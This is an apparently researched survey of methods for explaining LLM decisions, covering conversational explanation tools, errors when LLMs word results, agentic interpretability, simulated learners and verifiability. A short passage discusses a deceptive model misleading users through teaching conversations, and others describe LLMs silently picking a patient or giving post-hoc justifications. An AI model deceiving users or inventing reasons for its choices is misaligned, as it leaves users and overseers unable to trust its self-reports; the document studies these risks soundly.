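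A lender that uses an LLM to recommend decisions needs to explain the LLM itself. Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller (2022), in *Mediators*, took a step in this direction with a blueprint for an agent that explains models that process language. Their example is a model that labels "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" as a positive review. The agent would match each kind of question to a method:

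- If the user asks which words mattered most, feature attribution might identify "best" and "unpredictable".
- If the user asks for a valid opposite example, a counterfactual method might change these words to "worst" and "predictable".
- If the user asks what in the training data influenced the label, another method would look for a similar review, such as one praising a "delightfully unpredictable" comedy.
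- If the user asks for a reason in words, a language model might write that unpredictable comedies are funny.

Feldhus and colleagues include the written reason because people find such explanations convincing. They also include the other methods because a convincing reason alone could create unwarranted trust. They leave explaining text generation to future research.

*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts many of these ideas into practice by adapting TalkToModel to text. However, the models it explains are still classifiers, which label remarks in a dialogue, answer yes-or-no questions or detect offensive tweets. The written reasons come from a separate LLM, which receives the text and the classifier's label but no information about how the classifier reached it, so they may not reflect the classifier's actual reasons.

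Six people, four of them researchers on the project, used InterroLang's explanations to predict the classifiers' outputs. They were right 95% of the time with written reasons, 91% with word importances and 85% with counterfactuals. These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because a reader can often guess from an insulting tweet alone that a classifier will label it offensive. Some explanations that participants had found helpful led them to the wrong prediction.

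*LLMCheckup* (2024) makes the LLM being explained part of the interface. The LLM translates the user's request into a command for explanation tools, which then examine that same LLM. The LLM can also give its own reasons for its answers. The user therefore needs to know which explanations are tested results from the tools and which are the LLM's untested accounts of itself.

### What explaining the LLM itself would take

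Feldhus and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that most explanation methods need access to a model's gradients, parameters or training data, which ChatGPT's users don't have. Prompt counterfactuals don't need this access, so an interface could offer them as a function, as it can SHAP.

If the applicant whose letter mentioned eight months out of work asked whether this had affected the recommendation, the interface could run the masking test, with its 100 runs, and report the change in the refusal rate. For this to work, the bank would have to keep the exact prompt, the LLM version and its settings, and decide whether the tool should measure exact wording, meaning or the refusal rate.

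Slow replies would be another problem. TalkToModel typically replies in under two seconds, but each question here would need 100 runs of an LLM, and a search for the most influential phrases would need many more. The bank could run the tests people are most likely to ask for in advance.

The bank would also need a separate LLM to word the test results, because the one that recommended refusal might add reasons of its own that no test supports. A separate LLM that sees only the results could still invent reasons, but a checker could compare everything it wrote with those results. Agentic interpretability, a proposal in which a model would teach users about itself over many turns, relies much more on the model's own statements.

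SimXAI's review of related systems mentions KnowThyself, a 2025 assistant for examining LLMs in conversation. Nguyen and colleagues describe it and similar systems as demonstrations without an evaluation.

### Errors in translation

When the work is divided, the LLM can make a mistake when it turns the question into a function call and again when it turns the result into a sentence.

Barbu and colleagues measured mistakes of the first kind by testing six LLMs on 343 conversational turns about heart disease predictions. The best, a version of Google's Gemma 4, handled 90% correctly, and the worst 72%. When the user hadn't specified a patient, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes chose patient 0 or patient 1 without telling the user. At a bank, the same mistake could give an applicant a correct explanation of someone else's refusal. The system couldn't answer questions about treatment,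 but some LLMs responded to them by retrieving explanations of the patient's prediction.

The LLM's wording can be wrong even when the calculation is right. In the loan example, the LLM might leave out a condition and say that a higher income would have been enough, without mentioning credit history. It might also treat SHAP's ranking as proof that a smaller loan would have changed the decision, which the ranking alone can't establish. Or it might invent a cause, such as that large loans put too much strain on a family budget, when the logistic regression contains only a weight for the loan amount. Readers can also make these mistakes on their own, and *Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses conversation to correct them.

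In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (2025), Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared LLM-written replies with template replies in 20 excerpts from conversations about loans and diabetes. They gave an OpenAI model the conversation and the original explanation, and told it not to add anything. Nine AI experts and 11 lay people then rated the replies from 1 to 5. Both groups found the LLM's replies more coherent, plausible and useful. The table shows their average ratings for factual correctness.

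| Type of explanation | Experts, template | Experts, LLM | Lay people, template | Lay people, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Background knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| SHAP | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Experts rated the LLM's replies as less accurate overall. Lay people rated them as slightly more accurate, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. The results suggest that lay people didn't notice the problems that experts saw.

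The results depended heavily on the type of explanation. Experts found no loss of accuracy when the LLM rephrased background knowledge supplied as text. They criticised its counterfactuals, which sometimes added assumptions or lost essential conditions. SHAP replies did worst, partly because the researchers had reversed the usual direction of the chart's bars to help lay readers. They told the LLM about the change, but it sometimes still interpreted the bars in the usual way. Such a reply could lead an applicant to think that a fact had helped the application when it had hurt it.

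The ratings are only a rough measure of accuracy. Each type of explanation had just five excerpts, and even the experts who agreed most with each other agreed hardly more than chance on factual correctness. Some templates were stiff and technical, which may have lowered lay people's ratings of them. Still, lay people preferred the LLM's replies even for SHAP, where its errors were most serious. This preference matters because conversational explanations can increase over-reliance, where people accept a model's advice when it is wrong. Feustel and colleagues cite a comparison by He and others that found this effect.

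SimXAI provides a more direct measure because the researchers compared the LLM's replies with the explanation tools' output. The replies matched it for 93.6% of questions about sentiment analysis and 91.5% of those about heart rate. If errors were independent, a conversation with ten such replies would have a 48% to 59% chance of containing at least one mistake. A reply that matches the output can still mislead if the explanation method describes the classifier badly.

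### Restricting and checking the LLM

Structured output helps users catch misread questions. The Explainability Assistant displays its function calls and a description of its plan, so an applicant who reads and understands the plan could notice a wrong reference number or a loan amount left over from an earlier question.

The healthcare version also never passes the results to the LLM. The program runs the functions on local data and displays the output through templates, so the LLM can't misreport a SHAP value or send a patient's record to an outside company. But this makes the conversation less useful, because if a user asks what would happen if the second feature in a ranking changed, the LLM has no record of which feature was second.

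If the LLM does word the results, a second model can check its replies. Nguyen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether each SimXAI reply matched the tool's output, and its verdicts agreed with those of human judges about 90% of the time. But over 91% of the replies were correct, so approving every reply would have produced slightly higher agreement. A better test would measure how many of the incorrect replies the second model catches.

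Ordinary software could do some of the checking. If the explanation tool returns its result as structured data, a program can confirm that the reply includes every required condition and has the right numbers and directions of effect. It could catch the missing credit history or a reversed SHAP value, but it could not reliably detect an invented reason about family budgets. Displaying the original result beside the reply would at least let the applicant see that this reason was not part of the calculation.

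## Letting the model teach its users over many turns

A tool-based dialogue system answers only what users ask, and a user who doesn't know that an LLM reacts to gaps in employment won't ask about them. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the LLM take more of the initiative and teach people how it behaves, as a good tutor would. Interpretability is the study of how and why AI models behave as they do. "Agentic" here means that the model acts without waiting for an instruction at each step.

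The five researchers, all at Google DeepMind, worry that people will understand less and less about AI as it becomes more capable, so they value a user's understanding for its own sake as well as for practical goals such as debugging. In a companion forum post, *Agentic Interpretability* (2025), they present the idea as a strategy against gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as they leave more decisions to AI.

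### How a lesson would work

The definition has three parts: the model helps proactively, the exchange takes many turns, and the model and the user each build a mental model of the other to reason from.

Suppose the bank uses an LLM to read loan applicants' letters, and a loan officer remarks that the LLM refuses anyone who has been out of work. A system that only answers questions wouldn't respond, because the officer hasn't asked one. A teaching LLM would infer that the officer has overlooked repayment history. It might show the officer a letter that mentions a gap in employment and two repaid loans, and ask them to predict the LLM's recommendation. If the officer predicted wrongly, the LLM would try a different example.

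The LLM's picture of the officer could be just the earlier conversation or an explicit record of what the officer understands and finds confusing. Kim and colleagues argue that without either, the LLM would have to guess what the officer needs or explain everything at length.

LLMs can form such a picture in simple settings. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, used a task in which a simulated student crosses a map from top to bottom and collects points at each stop, but knows only some of the connections. The LLM sees the whole map and the student's route, and reveals one connection. An ideal teacher would value revealing connection $x$ at

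$$U(x) = \sum_{K} P(K \mid \text{route})\,\bigl(V(K \cup \{x\}) - V(K)\bigr)$$

Here $K$ is a set of connections the student might know, and $P(K \mid \text{route})$ is the probability of that set given the student's route. $V$ is the most points a student with that knowledge could collect. This formula fitted most of the LLMs' choices better than simpler rules, such as revealing the connection between the most valuable stops. First marking three connections the student probably didn't know had improved human teachers' choices, but prompting the LLMs to do this didn't reliably improve theirs.

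The simulated student always took the best route it knew, which makes its knowledge fairly easy to infer. Real learners make slips, and sometimes say they understand when they don't. LLMs may take such statements too literally. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had eight LLMs predict people's decisions in repeated rounds with an AI agent. Seeing the conversation made the predictions more accurate when people did what they had said they would do, and less accurate when they didn't. It barely helped overall on rounds where people had stated a decision.

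### Teaching compared with inspection

Kim and colleagues contrast their proposal, agentic interpretability, with "inspective" interpretability, in which researchers study a model's internals themselves. For example, researchers may try to find the exact circuit that produces a behaviour, in enough detail to detect deception. Unlike inspective work, agentic interpretability needs the model's cooperation and adapts to each user. The two can be combined, since a model could use what inspection has found when it teaches.

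Kim and colleagues give three hypothetical examples. In one, a model learns from the entire history of an AI project, including its code changes, failed experiments and the developers' discussions. Developers could then talk to the model about the next version. It would identify what each of them had missed and suggest hypotheses or point out overlooked patterns.

A conversational model could also teach people concepts they lack. Kim and colleagues borrow psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks they can't quite do alone but can do with guidance. They imagine a talking version of the chess program AlphaZero. It would detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then introduce a new concept, "super_chess_37", through puzzles at the right level. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how human Go players have already improved thanks to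 the moves of superhuman programs, even though AlphaGo couldn't discuss its moves. A fair test of a talking chess tutor would therefore compare it with studying the same games without explanations.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) develop something close to one component of this, a way to name a concept and ask the model to define it. They add an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small open model, and adjust only the numbers that represent that word. After training, using the word to ask for a kind of answer produces, for instance, a one-sentence reply. They then ask Gemma what the word means and test the description by replacing the word with it in the prompt.

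The table shows how far each version moved Gemma from its ordinary replies towards the training examples. Figures above 100% mean Gemma went further than the examples.

| Behaviour the word stands for | Invented word | Gemma's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
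| Average of all seven behaviours tested | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma's descriptions were therefore often accurate, in that they produced the right behaviour, but a person may not understand them. In an informal test, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant one-sentence answers, a meaning few people would guess. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the replies of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt and colleagues checked the descriptions by their effect on models, so we don't know how much they would teach a human reader.

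The last example is "open-model surgery". Researchers would talk to a model while switching off connections or strengthening signals inside it, and the model would explain what had changed. Kim and colleagues compare this to brain surgery on an awake patient, who talks so that the surgeon can map important functions. The nearest real experiments, like Pearson-Vogel and colleagues', test whether a model notices a planted concept. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes named the concept. However, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the extra "yes" answers in its own tests entirely to a general shift towards saying yes.

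### Objections to relying on the model

A deceptive model could use these conversations to mislead people. Kim and colleagues reply that most advanced LLMs did not consistently show severe, overt deception in mid-2025, and that this gave people time to catch up with them. They accept that agentic interpretability may be the wrong tool if a model deceives successfully, and they consider inspection a better fit for high-stakes safety work. This is a significant concession, because users can't tell from a friendly conversation whether the model is cooperating.

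Kim and colleagues still think that long questioning, especially during open-model surgery, would make it hard for a deceptive model to stay consistent. But honest mistakes also produce contradictions, such as the conflicting self-explanations that Teofili and colleagues found. Investigators would need a way to tell lies from mistakes.

Conversation can also miss important behaviour that nobody brings up. Kim and colleagues accept this in exchange for interactivity. How much it matters depends on the user. A loan officer mainly needs to know how the LLM treats common kinds of letter, while an auditor looking for discrimination against a small group must not miss a rare case.

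A further objection is that several people can examine the same list of SHAP weights and argue about it, but each user of a teaching model has a different conversation. Kim and colleagues suggest having the model write a report at the end, which people could check and improve. Two loan officers could then compare what they had learned. The same model would write both reports, though, so they could agree and still be wrong. A report would be more useful if it contained claims that others could test, such as how often the LLM refuses a particular letter with and without the mention of unemployment.

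The model may lack the knowledge it is supposed to teach. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models have little understanding of why they do well or badly, and compare them to native speakers who can't explain the grammar of their own language. They hope for "co-discovery", in which the user asks what the model would do in hypothetical cases and both learn from the answers. But Mayne and colleagues found that LLMs often misjudge which changes would alter their answers, so the model's answers to such questions may be wrong. The loan officer would do better to run the edited letter through the LLM in a separate conversation than to ask it to predict the result.

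### Evaluation when the learner is part of the method

In agentic interpretability, each person's replies affect what the model explains next, so researchers can't show hundreds of people the same explanation and measure how well they understand it, as they can with a SHAP ranking. Kim and colleagues call this dependence "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Even coworkers with the same education may want different explanations, and the LLM's replies vary too.

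A central criticism in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) is that a user's final interpretation depends on the path of the conversation, which makes results hard to reproduce and causes hard to isolate. The number of possible paths grows quickly. If a user could say any of five things at each turn and the LLM could reply in any of three ways, ten turns would allow about 577 billion conversations. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the model's explanations may be unfaithful.

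Researchers can test teaching conversations in a controlled trial even though the path of each conversation depends on what the user says. Classroom lessons also depend on what pupils say, yet researchers can randomly assign pupils to teaching methods and compare average results. Such a trial could show whether teaching conversations work better than a written explanation, but not which turn made the difference. A good average wouldn't guarantee that a particular user had learned the right thing, so each user would need a test.

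Kim and colleagues propose tests of this kind because they consider it impossible to measure a mental model directly. When the goal is to learn about the model, a user can predict its behaviour on new inputs, which is simulatability. For $n$ test cases, the score is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat c_i = f(x_i, y_i)\bigr]$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the model's output, and $f$ gives the property of interest. The user's prediction is $\hat c_i$, and the bracket counts as 1 when it is right and 0 otherwise. The loan officer might read 20 new letters and predict whether the LLM would refuse each one in most of its runs. If it refused only five, an officer who always predicted approval would score 75%, so the test needs a comparison group that hasn't had the lesson.

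When nobody can look up the right answer, as with a chess concept that only the model uses, Kim and colleagues recommend end-task measures, such as whether a player's rating rises. When the goal is to improve the model, they recommend measuring whether it performs better afterwards. For instance, a developer might learn from the model that it doesn't understand a code base well and needs the documentation in its prompt. They acknowledge that this may measure only the model's improvement, which other methods might match without teaching anyone anything.

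### Simulated learners

Human trials are slow and expensive, so Kim and colleagues also suggest using LLMs to play the user during development. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement, with a second LLM as judge.

Some evidence supports using models to simulate users when comparing fixed explanations. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted an experiment in which people learned to predict blood alcohol levels. In the original experiment, people were right 59.0% of the time in the control group, 61.4% with causal explanations and 63.6% with counterfactuals. The researchers gave 14 models a similar task with invented data, so that the models couldn't rely on knowing the formula. Thirteen models ranked the three conditions in an order that correlated positively with the human ranking, compared with the half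 expected by chance, and eight matched it exactly. But the explanations were fixed in advance, and the researchers recommend simulation as a complement to human testing.

A simulated learner may also be able to answer correctly before it is taught anything. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had LLMs predict a classifier's labels on test sets where the classifier was wrong half the time. An LLM that labelled every text correctly would score 50%. Given only the task and the label names, LLMs scored over 70% on several datasets, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations usually raised scores only a little. The problem could be worse in a teaching experiment if the same LLM played both teacher and student.

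*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information early and seldom objected to mistakes. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. If simulated students similarly explain every confusion clearly and never get annoyed, tests that use them will overstate how well a model teaches.

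*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Checking the simulators first may not be enough. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that none of four sets of checks detected a simulator altered to favour one agent, even though the bias changed the agents' rankings. More specialised simulators might help. *StudentSim* (2026) uses records of individual chess players, including their style and recent results, so it could capture a learner's weaknesses better than a general-purpose LLM does.

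### Treating the whole exchange as the explanation

A real learner may give up, as a patient does in one scenario in *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026). Margaret, who is 72, uses a health app that advises her to discuss something with her doctor. When she asks why, the app lists her fatigue reports, blood pressure readings and a medication adherence score of 61%. She reads the reply twice, doesn't understand it, and says nothing at her next appointment. The information was accurate, but the app gave it all at once and didn't check whether she understood it.

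Mathur and Desai argue that the unit of explanation should be the whole exchange, including its timing, tone and repair, such as rephrasing or asking what was unclear after a misunderstanding. They also include persona, the character a system seems to have, because people may find the same facts easier to question when they come from a warm assistant than from an authoritative one. Researchers would study explanations within real conversations instead of asking people to rate them in isolation.

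In another scenario, a student, Kimi, makes the same kind of algebra mistake three times, and an AI tutor gives her the same explanation each time. She is misreading which term to isolate, so repeating the steps doesn't help. A human tutor would ask what she thought had gone wrong. The example illustrates repair well, though the tutor is explaining algebra, not its own behaviour. Whether Kimi solves the next problem is a good test of an algebra explanation, but an explanation of an AI system also has to be faithful.

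The third scenario shows how these aims can conflict. David tells a travel assistant that he has a small budget, likes the outdoors and is travelling with a child. When he asks why it recommended a particular destination, the assistant replies that it chose family-friendly parks over cities because he had mentioned the child and outdoor activities. This satisfies David, but the assistant may have chosen the destination for some other reason and then searched the conversation for remarks that would justify it. As Mathur and Desai point out, he can't tell which happened, and the personal details may make him trust the reply more than he should.

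A developer could check with a prompt counterfactual, deleting David's two remarks separately and together to see whether the assistant recommends parks less often. This check is needed even if the assistant has a pleasant tone. Mathur and Desai suggest that qualities such as likeability and empathy may affect how people receive explanations, but a system designed only to score well on these qualities could get better at satisfying David without becoming more truthful.

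### What researchers have built

Mathur and Desai call their paper a provocation and report no experiment. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether a system that combines all three parts of agentic interpretability helps users understand the model better.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. An optional LLM tutor adapts its explanations to their knowledge and gives hints instead of quiz answers. But the tutorial teaches how LLMs work in general, not why a particular model behaves as it does.

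In *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (2024), Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues tested whether each side of a conversation learns from the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed diagnoses for X-rays or ways to make drug molecules, and gave its reasons. Each side labelled its messages to show whether it agreed, disagreed, had revised its view or rejected the other's altogether. A session met the strictest standard, "ultra-strong", for one side if that side revised its view at least once and otherwise only agreed. The name comes from the computer scientist Donald Michie's term for machines that teach people to perform better.

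In the X-ray sessions, a fixed database stood in for the radiologist, so the human side couldn't learn. Two chemists took part in the drug sessions, with 20 molecules each. Claude met the standard in 8 sessions with one chemist and 11 with the other, while neither chemist met it in any session. Both had advanced training in chemistry, so Claude may have had little to teach them about these molecules. A loan officer learning how an LLM treats applicants' letters would start out knowing much less about the subject.

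## Helping users check answers instead of explaining the mechanism

A loan officer who works with the same LLM every day has good reason to learn how it behaves. But for most people who ask an LLM a question, the more immediate problem is whether to act on the answer. Several researchers think explanations should help with that decision directly, even if the explanations reveal little about the model.

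### The case for changing the aim

In 2023, a high-school student asked his relative Upol Ehsan, an explainability researcher, whether ChatGPT could help with his homework. Ehsan tested it by asking for a summary of a paper he had co-written. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) reports that ChatGPT invented the authors' names and the publication details. ChatGPT also added a cultural dimension to the paper's framework, which has only social and technical ones. Ehsan spotted the false names immediately but almost missed the extra dimension.

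The student could have found the wrong sentence by comparing the summary with the paper. Opening up the model would not have helped him. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, where he couldn't inspect it, and with full access he would have found billions of numbers. Even a research tool that described what activates neuron 2142 wouldn't have shown him which sentence was wrong. Ehsan and Riedl therefore doubt that "opening the black box" is still a sensible goal for people without AI training. Sarkar reached a similar view of what users need through his argument about LLMs' accounts of themselves.

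Professionals also have trouble using explanations. In a survey of practitioners reported in *Position* (2026), 38.2% couldn't fit explanations into their work and 44.1% struggled to communicate them to decision-makers.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the strongest version of the argument, claiming that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's advice. In its main example, an AI reports that a maze has a way through. The person must either trust the AI or solve the maze, but if the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds. A list of the features that most influenced the AI would not help the person check the answer.

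Suppose the AI is right with probability $a$ and the person, working alone, with probability $h$. A person who can always tell whether the AI is right, and who solves the remaining cases unaided, will be right with probability

$$a + (1-a)\,h$$

Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that is right only 10% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time. Together they reach 82%, so even a poor AI helps a little if its answers are easy to check. With an AI at 70% and a person at 60%, the result would be 88%. Both calculations assume that checking never fails and that the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder than average for the person.

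Fok and Weld compared this theory with 29 results from published studies. By their classification, only five involved explanations that allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in three of the other 24, but in those three the AI's advice and confidence scores worked as well without an explanation. Fok and Weld classified the results themselves after the studies were published, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

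Many decisions also have no answer that anyone can check at the time. A loan officer can verify an applicant's income, but not whether the applicant will repay. In such forecasts, a checking aid can catch false facts, but the conclusion remains uncertain.

### Three routes around the model

Ehsan and Riedl want researchers to explain the whole arrangement of people and AI, and to judge an explanation by what users can do with it, such as change their inputs, contest a decision or learn when to avoid the system. They describe three ways to provide such explanations without looking inside the model.

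One way to help users check an answer is to show them how colleagues have treated the system's advice. In Ehsan and Riedl's example, a salesman called Aziz uses an AI tool that recommends a price and lists the main factors behind it, including his sales quota, costs and what other clients pay. He offers that price and the client walks out. He would have acted differently had he known that over 65% of his peers had rejected the tool's recommendation, and that a director had sold at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts. Ehsan and Riedl call this kind of record, of who did what, when and why, "social transparency". They cite a study of AI users in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare in which such records helped people judge how far to trust the AI.

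The director's reason is probably more useful to Aziz than the 65% figure, because he can ask whether it applies to his own client. Colleagues who can see each other's choices may also copy them, and then a high rejection rate is weak evidence about the tool. Someone using a chatbot alone at home has no record of colleagues' choices.

Another approach is to break a question into parts the user can check. Suppose a tenant asks an LLM whether her landlord can keep her deposit. The system could also ask the LLM which law applies and how long the landlord has to return the money, both of which she can look up. If the LLM gets these wrong, she has reason to doubt its main answer.

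How much she learns depends on the question. Suppose the LLM is right about deposits 70% of the time. Suppose also that it names the correct time limit in 95% of the cases where its main answer is right, and in 60% of those where it is wrong. After a correct time limit, the probability that the main answer is right is

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.95}{0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.60} \approx 0.79$$

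After an incorrect one, it falls to 0.23. With these invented figures, a mistake should lower the tenant's trust much more than a correct reply should raise it. The tenant would learn almost nothing from a sub-question that the LLM nearly always gets right. Ehsan and Riedl cite evidence that probing questions help users decide whether to trust an answer.

The remaining approach is to reveal "seams", the places where designers' assumptions don't match how people use a system. Ehsan and Riedl compare this to a map of the WiFi dead zones in a house, which lets people avoid them. For example, an AI system trained on North American data may fail in South Asia, and users there can be more careful if they know about the mismatch. To find seams, a development team imagines a failure, asks what the team could do to cause it, and works back to the faulty assumption. The team then decides which seams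 to show.

In a co-design study with 43 AI users, this process helped identify an AI's blind spots. The study was a design exercise, so it doesn't establish that people make better decisions with the finished product. Warnings about seams are also general, so the tenant can learn from one that a chatbot is unreliable on local law, but not whether its answer about her deposit is wrong. Developers also choose which seams to reveal, and they could leave out the ones that embarrass them.

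### An LLM that argues against the explanation

Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, argue that having an LLM reword a numerical explanation can make it more convincing without helping anyone notice when the AI is wrong. They propose having the LLM play devil's advocate and challenge the explanation.

For example, a counterfactual tool might report that a loan applicant would have been approved with $5,000 more in salary. An LLM could just reword this result, but one acting as a devil's advocate would question it, suggest other changes that might also have led to approval, and point out if the loan model seemed to rely too heavily on one feature. Suh and colleagues propose seven strategies for prompting an LLM to do this. The last column of the table adds the evidence each kind of challenge would need.

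| Strategy | What the LLM does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty awareness | Warns that the explanation may be unreliable in this case | Results for similar inputs |
| Alternative explanations | Points out that LIME and SHAP rank different features first | Output from both methods |
| Bias detection | Reports that predictions differ between groups | Results for many people in each group |
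| Counterfactual thinking | Shows small changes that would reverse the prediction | A run of the model on each changed input |
| Scrutinising assumptions | Asks users who disagree with the AI what they may have overlooked | Facts about the case |
| Explanation audit | Explains where the method's own assumptions fail | A check of those assumptions on the data |
| User-calibrated depth | Adjusts the detail to the user's expertise | Signs of what the user understands |

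An LLM instructed to find weaknesses can generate false ones as easily as it can generate false reasons. If a loan officer reads that a prediction is unstable when nobody has tested it, the officer may reject good advice. The proposal is therefore most convincing where a tool supplies the evidence, as it can for counterfactuals. One of the strategies, asking users who disagree with the AI what they have overlooked, could even increase over-reliance because it leads them to question their own judgment rather than the AI's.

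Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies still need testing, and they expect some users to dislike them. In an experiment they cite, designs that made people think harder about an AI's advice helped them catch its mistakes, but the same people rated those designs lowest. Suh and colleagues suggest introducing challenges gradually and letting users defend their decisions as part of a game.

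### Acting on an explanation that may be unfaithful

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge LLMs' self-explanations by actionability as well as by plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is actionable to the degree that it helps readers decide or do something. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt the usual tests of faithfulness, but still call actionability "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it". In their view, nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but a faithful one may be too technical for its reader or irrelevant to the task.

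This position is hard to reconcile with another part of their paper, where they advise decision-makers to treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. Fok and Weld go further, arguing that for a single decision, an unfaithful explanation is good enough if it lets the person verify the answer.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate claims about the case from claims about the model. Suppose the LLM's explanation in the earlier loan example includes the claim that a payslip is dated after the employer closed. The loan officer can check this and act on it if it is true, whether or not the date influenced the LLM. But if the explanation also gives the payslip as the reason the LLM recommended refusal, that claim has to be faithful to how the LLM reached its recommendation. Otherwise, the applicant could send a valid payslip and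 get the same recommendation again.

Herrewijnen and colleagues apply the idea of explanations as arguments to medicine. An LLM would present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor, with safeguards to stop it from choosing a diagnosis itself. They also suggest using several LLMs, which may raise different points, and call this "LLMs as advocates". They haven't built such a system. To test one, they suggest measuring whether people decide more accurately, how much time and effort they need, and whether groups consider a wider range of arguments before they agree.

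*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gives some early experimental evidence about two-sided arguments. High-school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly answered difficult questions in maths, physics and chemistry. Half of its answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people, and the table shows how often three of the groups accepted the AI's answers.

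| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer with arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer with arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Of the kinds of explanation tested, only two-sided arguments both raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by more than a few points. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so even the gap between 58.0% and 46.9% could be due to chance.

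Which version is better also depends on how often the AI is right. If people kept accepting answers at these rates, one-sided arguments would lead to more correct judgements once the AI was right more than about 64% of the time. This is because two-sided arguments make people reject more good answers. The calculation assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but in medicine or law, accepting a wrong answer may do far more harm than double-checking a right one.

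Actionability can be a loose standard by itself, because a false explanation can meet it by winning the user's trust. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined AI systems for choosing drug doses and placing students in courses. They identified 60 actions that the participants would take using 12 kinds of information. Some would take place away from the system, such as phoning a pharmacist or talking to another teacher. The list also includes changes of mind. When asked what action an explanation would lead to, one doctor said they would trust the application more.

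Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, set a stricter standard. They ask researchers to specify the action precisely and provide evidence that it leads to better results. They also define an action as a decision that people would not have made without the explanation.

### A diagnosis as a worked case

Suppose a doctor describes a patient with thirst, frequent urination and weight loss, and an LLM replies that the patient probably has diabetes. In *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, Tan, Xue and colleagues show what an explanation of the mechanism might look like by tracing a correct diagnosis of diabetes inside Gemma 2 2B. They did this by replacing parts of the network with transcoders, which produce nearly the same results using features that people can interpret more easily.

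The model relied mainly on direct associations between symptoms and the disease. Other paths in the network passed through intermediate medical concepts, and some of those were mistaken. Tan and colleagues argue that doctors need to understand a model's reasoning to know when to override it.

The doctor would still not know whether this patient has diabetes. Matching symptoms to a disease is often a reasonable way to reach a diagnosis, and a mistaken path elsewhere in the network doesn't make the conclusion wrong. Fok and Weld point out that an AI can be wrong for a reason that seems credible, or right for a bad reason. In the second case, the doctor might reject a correct diagnosis.

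A checking aid would instead list the patient's findings for and against diabetes and mention other conditions that could explain them, such as an overactive thyroid for the weight loss. It would link to a clinical guideline and suggest a blood glucose test. The doctor would need to compare the list with the patient's records, in case the LLM had left out or made up a finding. But the test result would be informative however the model had produced its answer.

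The mistaken paths matter more to the model's developer, because they might lead to a wrong diagnosis for a patient with less typical symptoms. Tan and colleagues found that medical training strengthened features linked to correct reasoning and weakened those linked to mistakes. But they had identified these features by hand in only ten examples, and the model's accuracy on a medical benchmark rose only from 50.8% to 52.3%.

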